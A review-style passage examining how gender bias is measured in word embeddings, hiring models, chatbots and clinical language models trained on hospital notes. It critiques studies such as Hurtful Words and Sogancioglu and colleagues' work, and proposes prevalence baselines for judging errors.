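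Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps and barely affected overall accuracy, but much of the pattern remained. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a network still predicted the person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time, relying on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation network also gave "women" more weight once the pronouns were gone. It did so even for occupations with little or no gap, so using gender information doesn't always produce unequal results.

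An embedding can undo the deletion of pronouns from training biographies. When De-Arteaga and colleagues took the network trained on biographies without pronouns and tested it on biographies that contained them, it gave "she" a great deal of weight. They attribute this to the static vectors, which let a network apply what it has learned about one word to others with similar vectors.

Delobelle and colleagues later fine-tuned five contextual models on these biographies and compared the gaps with several embedding scores. They found that the gaps correlated strongly with Tan and Celis's association test and more weakly with some other scores. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits their earlier finding that a word's own vector gives more consistent scores than a sentence vector.

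### Embedding models in hiring software

Recruitment software often turns a CV or job advertisement into one vector and ranks candidates by similarity, or trains a scoring program on the vectors. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models in such a scoring program, using 24,000 synthetic CVs that each had an unbiased suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained the program on the biased scores, as an employer with a history of discrimination would, and checked how many of the 100 candidates with the highest unbiased scores it placed in its top 100.

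The table shows how often a classifier could identify a candidate's gender, and the share of the best men the program found minus the share of the best women, in percentage points. "Scrubbed" means without names, pronouns or titles.

| Model | Gender identified | Gender identified, scrubbed | Gap | Gap, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (static) | 98.5% | 74.5% | 56.8 | 19.0 |
| GloVe (static) | 97.6% | 75.7% | 62.7 | 20.8 |
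| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% | 52.6 | 15.0 |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 76.8% | 54.5 | 12.9 |
| MPNet | 99.3% | 77.0% | 54.5 | 15.0 |
| MPNet, tuned for sentences | 97.7% | 75.4% | 48.6 | 12.9 |
| MiniLM, tuned for sentences | 98.4% | 74.9% | 52.6 | 20.9 |
| OpenAI large | 99.5% | 80.2% | 48.8 | 15.1 |
| OpenAI small | 99.2% | 76.6% | 52.7 | 8.9 |

These figures allow a small version of the valid test. If models that reveal gender more clearly led to more unequal rankings, the two measures would correlate positively. The correlation calculated from the table is −0.35 for the original biographies and −0.38 for the scrubbed ones. Neither is close to significant with nine models, but they give no sign that the amount of gender information in a model's vectors predicts how unfairly the program will rank people. The biased scores the program learned from were the same for every model and probably mattered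 much more.

The table also contains a rare direct comparison of static and contextual models in an application. The average gap was about 60 points for the two static models and 52 for the seven contextual ones. After scrubbing, it was 20 points for the static models and 14 for the contextual ones, so scrubbing the text narrowed the gap far more than switching models did. The smaller gaps for contextual models give some support to the view that they are less biased, but the differences between models amount to only a few people. The reported percentages fit a list of 49 men and 51 women, of whom the program using GloVe found 48 men and 18 women and the one using BERT found 45 men and 20 women. Another training run could easily change the order of the models.

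Other studies of hiring models measure bias only with embedding scores. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) adapted MPNet to match jobs with skills and tested it with SEAT before and after the adaptation. It reports significant associations between gender and occupation in both cases, with larger effects after the adaptation on a test built from a European list of occupations. The adapted model was better at matching jobs with skills, so improving a model for its task doesn't necessarily remove its stereotypes.

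*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, treating a lower figure as more bias. The average was 0.776 for an open model called E5 and 0.599 for a version of it trained to imitate another model's outputs. But the lower figure could also mean that all biographies had moved apart, regardless of gender. When Yadav shifted the vectors so that their average was zero, or removed the directions in which they varied most, the difference between the models became unstable and sometimes reversed. The study did not test whether either model ranks candidates unfairly.

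### Large language models

Large language models still link occupations to gender. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examined how Apertus-8B-Base, a model without chatbot training, continues "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". Likely continuations for women's names included "nurse" (17.9%) and "teacher" (16.3%), while men's names often led to "professional" (18.5%) and then "soccer player". But "lawyer" leaned towards women's names by about 60 to 40.

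Chatbots show similar patterns. In *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked five Chinese models to write 16,200 profiles of people with common surnames in 12 occupations. The correlation between occupation and gender ranged from 0.28 to 0.45. The exact figures mean little because this kind of correlation requires giving each occupation a number, and different numbers would change the result.

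Many current models reject stereotypes when someone asks about them directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which gave the neutral answer to 98% of questions that invited a stereotype without supplying enough information. They then tested it and seven other models indirectly. In one test, the model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and has to write one of them after each word in a list about weddings and offices. The score is

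bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

If each name gets seven words, six of which fit the stereotype, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. Random assignment gives about 0, and a perfect match gives 1. All eight models associated boys more with science and girls more with the humanities.

A second test required decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a management workshop and who should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It showed less bias when it judged one person at a time, which may be why tests of a single person find so little bias.

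Bai and colleagues also checked whether the word test or embedding scores better predicted GPT-4's decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a word test score of 1 as at a score of 0. Embedding scores also predicted decisions, but less well. These scores came from OpenAI's separate embedding models because the company does not release GPT-4's own vectors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of recruitment, also took its association scores from different models than the chatbots it tested, so it treats the scores only as indirect evidence.

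The 2.7 figure probably overstates how well word associations predict decisions in general. GPT-4 wrote the word list and then made the decision in the same prompt, so the list could have influenced the decision. The decision tasks also closely resembled the word lists and didn't include any information about who was better qualified.

A study with more realistic decisions found almost no link, though it concerned social class instead of gender. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with upper-class and common Chilean surnames. When guessing where people had studied, seven of the eight models gave those with upper-class surnames a significantly higher probability of having attended a prestigious school or university, by as much as 62 percentage points. The models then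 scored applications for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities that were identical except for the applicant's name. For five models, the surname's effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other three clearly favoured the upper-class names. The correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on scores was 0.20 across the eight models, and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair.

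The two studies' results may differ because Abdullah X gave the models relevant evidence about each applicant. Stereotypes similarly affected coreference systems' answers most when the sentence gave few other clues. A model could then treat applicants alike when it has equal evidence about them, but still rely on gender when a request is vague.

Models that are sensitive to names do not all favour the same people. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a DeepSeek model rated a CV for a human resources job higher when it had a woman's name than when it had no name, but did not do the same for men's names. A Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had any name, male or female. A score that measured only how strongly these models associate jobs with gender would not have predicted either result.

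### What embedding scores can still show

Defenders of embedding scores reply that the scores were never meant only to forecast harm. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that word vectors pick up human associations from text, and Garg and colleagues used embeddings to trace how American writing about women's work changed over the twentieth century. Such studies don't depend on what a hiring program would do with the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe WEAT as a good descriptive measure for social science, but advise developers not to rely on it. The defence is strongest for static embeddings trained on a known body of text. With a contextual model, the score also depends on the test sentences and the choice of vector, so it is harder to treat it as a description of what people wrote.

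Bai and colleagues make a more practical case for their word test, and their argument also applies to embedding scores. Nobody can list every decision that a general-purpose model will make, so a quick test of its associations can show where to look for discrimination. This is reasonable as long as researchers follow up a high score by testing the application itself and don't treat a low score as a substitute for that test. Lange, Koliousis and colleagues (2025) went further in *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?* They examined analogies and cosines linking psychiatric diagnoses to words such as "employable", and concluded that word2vec and GloVe appear safe to use in other software, although they had not tested any hiring system.

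## How the occupation tests were carried over to clinical models

Starting in 2020, researchers reused these methods on language models for medicine, with diseases in place of occupations. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applied the log probability score to a BERT model trained on hospital notes and tested classifiers built on that model. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) measured Direct Bias in a static and a contextual embedding and concluded that the contextual one was less biased, as Basta and colleagues had for occupations.

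### The hospital notes and the models

Most of this research uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that it covers 38,597 adults treated between 2001 and 2012, and 7,870 newborns. The database also contains about two million free-text notes, such as nurses' observations, reports on scans and discharge summaries. Researchers can use it for free once they have taken a course on protecting research participants and signed an agreement. Software removed patients' names and other identifying details from the notes, but left words such as "he", "she" and "man".

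The patients are not typical of the population. Their median age was about 66, 55.9% were male, and circulatory disease was the main diagnosis in over a third of adult stays. A model trained on these notes learns which patients with a disease reached intensive care in one hospital, and they may differ from the wider group of people who have the disease. The successor dataset, MIMIC-IV, covers about 365,000 people, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying it. They all come from the same hospital.

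Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, trained BERT further on the MIMIC-III notes. They released two versions, both known as Clinical-BERT. One started from the original BERT and the other from BioBERT, a model already trained on biomedical research articles. On a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, the original BERT was right 77.6% of the time and the clinical versions were right 80.8% and 82.7% of the time. The extra training also changed which words the model treats as similar. In BioBERT, the words closest to "discharge" included "wave" and "sight", while in Clinical-BERT they all concerned hospital care.

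BioWordVec is the static embedding in these comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained it with fastText on the titles and abstracts of 27.6 million articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, and on a standard list of medical subject headings (*BioWordVec, improving biomedical word embeddings with subword information and MeSH*, 2019). It represents each word with 200 numbers. Because fastText uses fragments of a word's spelling, it represents rare terms well, such as "deltaproteobacteria", whose parts "proteo" and "bacteria" appear in many other words.

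### Filling in the patient's gender

Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained their own model instead of using Clinical-BERT, partly because they wanted to start from SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers. They wrote sentences in the style of the notes, such as "this is a 50 yo ___ with a hx of heroin addiction", where "yo" means "years old" and "hx" means "history". They varied the details and abbreviations to make between 256 and 18,000 sentences for each of eight medical topics, then calculated log probability scores for male and female words in the blank.

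The table gives the score for male words minus the score for female words, so a positive number means the topic makes a male word more likely. An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two (p < 0.01).

| Topic | Men's share of patients | SciBERT | After training on the notes | Score that would match the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86* | 0.36 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07* | 0.02 |
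| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84* | 0.00 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72* | −0.16 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13* | 0.62* | 0.11 |
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54* | 0.06 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25* | 0.35* | −0.30 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 | 0.04 |

SciBERT leaned slightly female on most of the eight topics. After training on the notes, the model leaned male on seven of them, and all seven differences were significant. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute the change to the notes, since men are the majority of patients for every topic except mental illness.

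The last column, which is not in the paper, tests that explanation. The score is meant to remove a model's general preference for male words, so a topic should score above zero only if men are more common among its patients than in the database as a whole. If p is men's share of a topic's patients, a model that matched the notes would score

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(0.559 / 0.441)

For HIV this is 0.36, so the topic should multiply the odds of a male word by about 1.4. In the trained model it multiplied them by about 6.4. Hypertension should have had no effect, but it more than doubled the odds. Mental illness also made male words more likely, although most of the patients were women.

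The notes therefore don't fully explain the scores. Across the eight topics, the scores correlate with men's share of patients at 0.58, which is not significant with so few topics, and the correlation falls to 0.06 without HIV. Kurita and colleagues' results suggest a more likely explanation, that the model tends to favor "he" whatever the topic, because they found that most kinds of words raised the probability of "he" in ordinary BERT. Zhang, Lu and colleagues could have checked this with sentences unrelated to gender, such as one about a patient arriving by ambulance, but they didn't.

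The hypertension result is wrong both for the general population, where about as many women as men have the condition, and for this hospital, where it was slightly more common among women. The paper's appendix says that 42.4% of the men and 40.0% of the women were diagnosed with essential hypertension, the most common form. But these columns are evidently swapped, because 56% of the patients are men and only the reverse order produces the overall figure of 41.07%.

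A later study also found that a clinical model's associations often don't follow its training text. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, took 98 sentences from the MIMIC-III notes, described the patient as a white man, a Black woman and so on, and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "refused" and "agreed". "Refused" was less likely for white women than for white men. Soetan compared 32 significant differences like this one, most of them involving race, with how often the words appear in notes about each group. In 21 cases, the difference in the model was in the opposite direction from the difference in the notes.

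Soetan concludes that the model mostly amplifies bias instead of inheriting it, but the result is better evidence that the model's associations are unrelated to word frequencies in the notes. Amplification would mean a stronger lean in the same direction as the notes. If the associations were unrelated to the notes, about 16 of the 32 would point the opposite way by chance, and the observed 21 is not significantly more than that.

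Medical training also does not reliably teach a model which sex a disease affects. *CLIMB* (2024), a set of bias tests for large language models, includes diagnoses that only women or only men can have. An early Mistral model preferred the correct sex for 81% of the male diagnoses and 13% of the female ones, and BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, had identical scores. Some medically trained models did worse than the general models they came from. The preferences were usually small, so these models may barely have distinguished the sexes.

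### Gaps between men and women in 57 predictions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether classifiers that used their model worked equally well for men and women. They built 57 classifiers. One predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The others predicted 25 groups of diseases and three broader categories, such as any chronic disease. Each of these had two classifiers, one using a single early note and the other a fuller set of notes. The classifiers also received the patient's age and standard scores of illness severity. The researchers kept the BERT model fixed, so its vectors were the ones they had already examined for bias.

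They compared men and women on three measures. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a disease. The classifier correctly identifies 160 of those men and 70 of those women, and wrongly flags 80 healthy men and 90 healthy women.

| Measure | Question | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | What share of all patients does it flag? | 24% | 16% | 8 points |
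| Recall | What share of the ill patients does it find? | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Specificity | What share of the healthy patients does it leave unflagged? | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The measures can disagree, and demographic parity is a poor standard for medicine. Once the swapped columns are corrected, 38.0% of the men in the fuller set of notes and 25.8% of the women had hardening of the coronary arteries or a related heart disease. A perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 12 points for this disease, and closing the gap would mean missing ill men or flagging healthy women. Zhang, Lu and colleagues give most weight to recall, because missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm.

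Out of 57 classifiers, the following numbers had significant gaps between men and women. "Corrected" means after adjusting for the number of tests.

| Measure | Significant gaps | Favouring men | Significant gaps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 25 | 9 | 23 |
| Specificity | 20 | 16 | 16 |

Chance alone would produce only about three significant gaps per measure, so the classifiers do treat men and women differently on some tasks. It is less clear that they favour men. Zhang, Lu and colleagues write that recall favours the majority group, but tossing a coin 13 times would often give a split as uneven as eight to five. Their corrected results don't settle this, because they report that 30% of the six remaining recall gaps favour men, and 30% of six is not a whole number.

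The gap in specificity is more consistent. In 16 of 20 cases, the classifiers were more likely to give a false positive for a healthy woman than for a healthy man. But these are not 20 independent findings, because most diseases appear twice among the 57 tasks.

It is also hard to tell how much of any gap comes from the BERT model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that women in the data may have more complex combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to detect. The study took its correct answers from the hospital's billing codes, which may themselves be biased. If doctors overlooked heart disease in some women, a classifier that overlooked it in the same women would be marked as correct. The study didn't include a static embedding, so it can't show whether a contextual model makes the gaps larger or smaller.

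### An attempt to remove gender from the vectors

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps with *adversarial debiasing*. They added a second network and trained it to predict the patient's gender from BERT's vector for a passage. As this network learned, they adjusted BERT to make gender harder to predict, while continuing BERT's usual training on filling in blanks. If this worked fully, the vector would still describe the illness but contain no information about the patient's gender.

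The number of significant recall gaps fell from 13 to 9, but 25 gaps in demographic parity and 20 in specificity remained. The fall in recall gaps may not be due to the debiasing, since the study compares only one model of each kind and retraining alone can change such counts. The classifiers were about as accurate as before.

The debiased vectors still contained information about patients' gender. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a new classifier to identify gender from the vectors, and measured how often it could tell which was which when given one male and one female patient. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 91.7% with the original vectors and 86.7% with the debiased ones. BERT had been trained to produce vectors that misled the network it trained against, but those vectors kept most of the gender information. Hard debiasing has a similar result in static vectors.

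Removing all gender information from the vectors would have caused a different problem, because predictions based on them would tend towards demographic parity even for diseases that are much more common in one sex. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest instead debiasing the model while training it for a particular task, when developers can aim for equal recall.

### Direct Bias for diseases and personality traits

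Sogancioglu and colleagues measured Direct Bias in BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT for three lists of terms from the web: 221 mental disorders, 15 sexually transmitted diseases and 639 personality traits, such as "accessible" and "abrasive". They chose the two kinds of disease because earlier research had found gender bias in how doctors diagnose them. The last two columns divide each score by its chance level, the score that random vectors with the same number of dimensions would produce. The chance level is 0.056 for BioWordVec's 200 dimensions and 0.029 for Clinical-BERT's 768.

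| Category | BioWordVec | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec, relative to chance | Clinical-BERT, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Personality traits | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The paper states that BioWordVec is more biased than Clinical-BERT in all three categories, but their scores for sexually transmitted diseases are the same to two decimal places. Relative to chance, BioWordVec is more biased only for mental disorders, while Clinical-BERT is much more biased for sexually transmitted diseases and the two are about equal for personality traits.

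These scores don't show whether Clinical-BERT is more biased than BioWordVec, less biased or equally biased. With only 15 terms, random vectors would often score as low as 0.04 in BioWordVec, and rounding affects scores this small. The chance level also doesn't account for crowding. If Clinical-BERT's vectors are as crowded as those of ordinary BERT, that alone could reduce a cosine of 0.08 to about 0.03.

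Averaging word vectors may also have affected the one clear difference. BioWordVec has vectors only for single words, so Sogancioglu and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in a term such as "bipolar disorder". Many mental disorders have "disorder" in their names, so any gender lean in that word affects all of those terms. Suppose "disorder" has a cosine of 0.10 with the gender direction, "bipolar" 0.02 and "panic" −0.02, where positive means female. If the vectors have equal lengths and "disorder" has a cosine of 0.4 with each of the other two words, "bipolar disorder" scores 0.07 and "panic disorder" 0.05. Both terms lean female mainly because of "disorder", even though "panic" on its own leans male.

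Clinical-BERT needs a sentence as input, so Sogancioglu and colleagues used one sentence template for each category. The template for mental disorders called each one "a type of mental health disorder" and placed it on a standard list of hospital diagnosis codes. The template for sexually transmitted diseases was similar, but the one for traits was "X is a type of personality traits", which is ungrammatical and makes even less sense with an adjective such as "abrasive". The differences between categories in Clinical-BERT may therefore come partly from the templates. One template per category is too few, given how much Delobelle and colleagues' scores changed with the wording.

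### Whether the result confirms the ELMo study

Sogancioglu and colleagues describe their result as "in line with" Basta and colleagues' finding for ELMo. The raw scores are similar, at 0.08 for the static embedding and 0.03 for the contextual model, for both occupations and mental disorders. But both studies compared a static embedding of 200 or 300 dimensions with a contextual model with several times as many, so both would tend to find a lower score for the contextual model even if the two kinds were equally biased. Because the studies share this flaw, their agreement adds little evidence. Sogancioglu and colleagues also didn't repeat the clustering and classification tests, which don't use the gender direction.

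They attribute the lower scores to context, which they say helps a model represent a word better. They give the hypothetical example of "autistic" being used both as an insult and as a medical term, two uses that only a contextual model could separate. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but BioWordVec learned from medical text, where the insult should be rare. The experiment also couldn't test the argument, because they put every disorder in the same sentence and no term appeared in two senses.

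The two models learned from different text, which weakens the comparison. Sogancioglu and colleagues state that both trained on all the MIMIC-III notes and are therefore comparable, but the original BioWordVec used no hospital notes. A later version added them to text from PubMed. In *BioSentVec* (2018), the paper that Sogancioglu and colleagues cite for BioWordVec, Chen, Peng and Lu count 4.35 billion words and punctuation marks in PubMed and 0.54 billion in the MIMIC-III notes, so the notes make up only 11% of the combined text. Clinical-BERT's final training was entirely on the notes, after earlier training on Wikipedia and books. BioWordVec therefore mostly reflects how researchers write about groups of patients, while Clinical-BERT is more strongly influenced by how hospital staff write about individuals.

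Researchers have also adapted the association test to medicine, with a better check against chance. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* tested BioBERT and other models with lists of medical conditions instead of occupations. It added unrelated words such as "rock" and "sky" to the lists of male and female words, to see whether the gendered words were more strongly associated with the conditions than the unrelated words were. The gendered words usually were for conditions linked to one sex, and "woman", "she" and "her" were among the words with the strongest effects. For more general conditions, the gendered words stood out much less. A similar comparison would have shown whether Clinical-BERT's 0.03 reflects gender or only the usual overlap between any two directions.

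Researchers have also used the gender direction to study chatbots' medical reasoning. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) converts a chatbot's explanation of a clinical case into a vector and measures how far that vector lies along the gender direction. A separate BERT-based model produces the vector, so the score depends on that model's associations as well as on what the chatbot wrote.

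### Predicting depression from hospital notes

*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) extended the comparison to four embeddings and tested them in an application. It first measured Direct Bias for words related to depression, such as "depressed", "anxiety" and "falling asleep".

| Embedding | Type | Training text | Direct Bias | Relative to chance | Lean |
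|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Static | Google News | 0.04 | 0.9 | Female |
| BERT | Contextual | Wikipedia and books | 0.02 | 0.7 | Female |
| BioWordVec | Static | PubMed | 0.09 | 1.6 | Male |
| Clinical-BERT | Contextual | Hospital notes, after general text | 0.04 | 1.4 | Male |

The static embedding in each pair has about twice the raw score of the contextual one. Most of that difference disappears when the scores are measured relative to chance, and the larger difference is then between embeddings trained on general text and those trained on medical text. Sogancioglu and Kaya write that one can't directly compare static and contextual scores, a more cautious position than the earlier paper's, but they still list the lower contextual scores among their conclusions and note that previous studies had found the same.

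They then trained classifiers to recognise depression from MIMIC-III notes that two experts had labelled. The training set had 360 notes, with equal numbers of men and women and of patients with and without depression. To test the classifiers, they copied each of the other 312 notes and swapped the pronouns, so that "he" became "she". The two versions differ only in their pronouns, so any difference in the predictions must come from the pronouns. This is a cleaner test than the 57 predictions in *Hurtful Words*, where the men and women were different patients. Swapping the pronouns changed the prediction for 10 to 30 of the 312 notes (3% to 10%).

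To find out where the difference came from, Sogancioglu and Kaya trained each classifier on four versions of the training notes: the original notes, the same notes with pronouns swapped, the notes with pronouns removed or made neutral, and the original and swapped notes together. They then compared how often each classifier missed depression in the male and female versions of the test notes. The table gives the lower rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means the rates were equal. The word in brackets shows whose depression the classifier missed less often. These results are for a support vector machine, one of three types of classifier they tried.

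| Embedding | Original | Swapped | Without gendered pronouns | Original and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.90 (women) | 0.95 (women) | 0.36 (women) | 0.97 (men) |
| BERT | 0.95 (women) | 0.93 (men) | 0.76 (women) | 0.97 (women) |
| BioWordVec | 0.90 (men) | 0.96 (men) | 0.72 (men) | 0.97 (men) |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.81 (women) | 0.61 (men) | 0.62 (men) | 0.97 (women) |

Removing the pronouns from the training notes made the inequality worse for all four embeddings. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found something similar with biographies. A classifier trained without "he" or "she" cannot learn that they are irrelevant to depression, so when they appear in the test notes, their vectors affect its predictions. If "she" is closer to "depressed" than "he" is, the classifier is more likely to label a note as depression when it contains "she".

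The direction of the inequality supports this explanation. With the pronouns removed, ten of the twelve combinations of embedding and classifier favoured the gender that the embedding associated with depression, and the other two treated the genders equally. The twelve results come from only four embeddings, so the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is good evidence that an embedding's associations can affect a diagnosis.

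In this application, the Direct Bias score indicated which gender a classifier would favour but not by how much. Word2vec had less than half of BioWordVec's score but produced the most unequal result in the table, and Sogancioglu and Kaya found no clear correlation between the score and the effect on predictions.

The swapped notes provide some evidence that contextual embeddings passed less of their own bias to the classifier than static embeddings did. If a classifier learned its bias only from the training notes, swapping the pronouns should reverse which gender it favours. This happened in all six combinations with a contextual embedding. With a static embedding, the classifier favoured the same gender as before in four of six combinations. But many of the ratios were close to 1, so a few notes could change which gender was favoured.

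Training on the original and swapped notes together worked best. It raised the average ratio across the twelve combinations from 0.90 to 0.95, and none was below 0.90. The ratio improved most where the inequality had been large. For example, it rose from 0.61 to 0.93 for word2vec with a small neural network. Two combinations became slightly less equal. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved a little, although none of the classifiers was very accurate.

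The paper gives ratios but not the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how many patients such a system would affect. A ratio of 0.36 could mean that the system missed depression in 10% of women and 28% of men, or in 20% and 56%. The remedy also depends on the type of text. Nurses and doctors write about patients in the third person, so swapping pronouns changes most of the information about gender. Sogancioglu and Kaya expect this to be much harder with text that patients write themselves, such as social media posts, where clues to gender are spread throughout the text.

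## When a link between gender and a disease is an error

Tests of occupational bias assume that a neutral word should have no association with gender. That is reasonable for "nurse" and "engineer", since anyone can do either job, but not for many diseases. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* gives the example of breast cancer. Forecasts for the United States in 2021 were about 280,000 new cases in women and 2,000 in men. An embedding that placed "breast cancer" equally close to "she" and "he" would get a perfect score on a test of occupational bias, but it would not reflect that the disease is far more common in women.

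### Medical knowledge or a record of past bias

Sogancioglu and colleagues therefore divide associations into two kinds. An *accurate* association links a disease to the gender in which it is more common. A *conflicting* association links a disease to one gender without support from medical statistics. They argue that a medical model needs accurate associations because they help it recognise a disease from its symptoms, while conflicting ones make this harder.

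The main objection is that medical statistics usually count diagnoses, and the number of diagnoses can differ from the number of people who are ill. Doctors tend to check women for the heart disease symptoms typical of men, although women's symptoms are slightly different. The reverse can happen with depression. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, cite research showing that clinicians diagnose depression more often in women than in men with identical symptoms. Suppose a disease is equally common in both sexes, but doctors recognise it in 80% of the men who have it and 60% of the women. Women will then make up only 43% of recorded cases. A model that has learned this figure will match the statistics but repeat the doctors' mistake.

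The effect of underdiagnosis in men depends on the disease. It could hardly explain a ratio of 140 women to 1 man in breast cancer, but it could explain a good part of a modest gender difference in depression.

Sogancioglu and colleagues apply both standards to mental illness, inconsistently. Early in the paper, they write that a female lean would be conflicting because women's higher rate of diagnosis seems to come from social and statistical bias. Later, they treat the same diagnosis rates as correct and count a male lean for depression as conflicting. If both rules applied, neither lean could be accurate. They leave substance abuse unresolved because men are diagnosed with it more often but may have underlying depression.

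### Five disorders in two clinical models

The table gives their scores for five disorders in Clinical-BERT, the contextual model, and BioWordVec, the static embedding. A positive score means the disorder leans female, and a negative score means it leans male.

| Disorder | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec | More common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.11 | −0.01 | Women |
| Schizophrenia | 0.04 | 0.06 | Neither |
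| Bipolar disorder | 0.06 | 0.09 | Neither |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.09 | 0.15 | Neither |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 0.10 | 0.19 | Men |

All ten scores conflict with the last column, but several are too small to mean much. The chance level is about 0.03 for Clinical-BERT and 0.06 for BioWordVec. BioWordVec's −0.01 for depression is therefore no evidence of a male lean, and its 0.06 for schizophrenia is about the chance level. Clinical-BERT's −0.11 for depression is harder to attribute to chance. The largest conflict is antisocial personality disorder in BioWordVec, which Sogancioglu and colleagues hardly discuss.

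The other four disorders all lean female in both models, which suggests that many psychiatric terms do. If so, a score of 0.06 would not set schizophrenia apart from other psychiatric terms. Three of the four names also contain the word "disorder", which may push their BioWordVec scores in the same direction.

The paper contradicts itself on depression. Its table and introduction report a male lean, but its discussion describes depression as closer to women and attributes this to women's higher rate of diagnosis. The table is probably right, since Sogancioglu and Kaya later found that words related to depression leaned male in both models.

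### How a baseline turns an association into an error

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 made 97% of its invented rheumatoid arthritis patients women. This figure alone can't show whether the model is biased, because the disease really is more common in women. A prevalence baseline supplies the missing comparison:

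error = share of women among the model's patients − share of women among real patients

Ahsan and colleagues put the real share at about 66%, which makes the error 31 percentage points, but their source dates from 1980. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 74.1%, which would reduce the error to 23 points. The exaggeration is large either way, but if it were smaller, the choice of baseline could decide the result.

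Cosines are harder to compare with prevalence, because nobody knows what cosine a disease should have if 66% of its patients are women. One solution would be to fit a line through the scores of many diseases:

expected cosine = a + b × log(cases in women / cases in men)

The logarithm is 0 for a disease that is equally common in both sexes and about 4.9 for breast cancer. The slope b measures how closely the cosines follow prevalence, and a is the lean that all the diseases share. A disease's error is its distance from the line. Schizophrenia's female lean would count as an error only if it were stronger than the lean of other diseases that affect the sexes equally. Garg and colleagues used employment shares in much the same way for occupations.

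### Sixty years of medical papers

Changes over time are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings*, Rios, Joshi and Shin (2020) trained a separate skip-gram embedding for each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, using the titles and abstracts of 26 million PubMed articles. They first ran association tests for familiar stereotypes. The links between men and careers, science and strength weakened over the period. The career link was still strong in the 1990s, with an effect size above 1.5, but had nearly disappeared by the 2010s. The test that contrasts intelligence with appearance showed little bias before 1990, then a sharp rise in the association of men with intelligence and women with appearance. Mathematics was slightly closer to women throughout.

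For occupations and mental disorders, Rios and colleagues used a test that needs only one list of target words. The test averages the vectors for male words and, separately, for female words, ranks the targets by closeness to each average, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same. For occupations, the correlation rose from 0.83 in the 1960s to 0.94 in the 1990s, so bias fell. For mental disorders, it stayed between 0.90 and 0.94.

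Part of the improvement for occupations may have come from better embeddings. PubMed has nearly three times as many articles from the 1990s as from the 1960s, and the 1990s embedding agreed best with doctors' ratings of how similar medical terms are. Rios and colleagues noticed that the bias scores varied with this measure of quality.

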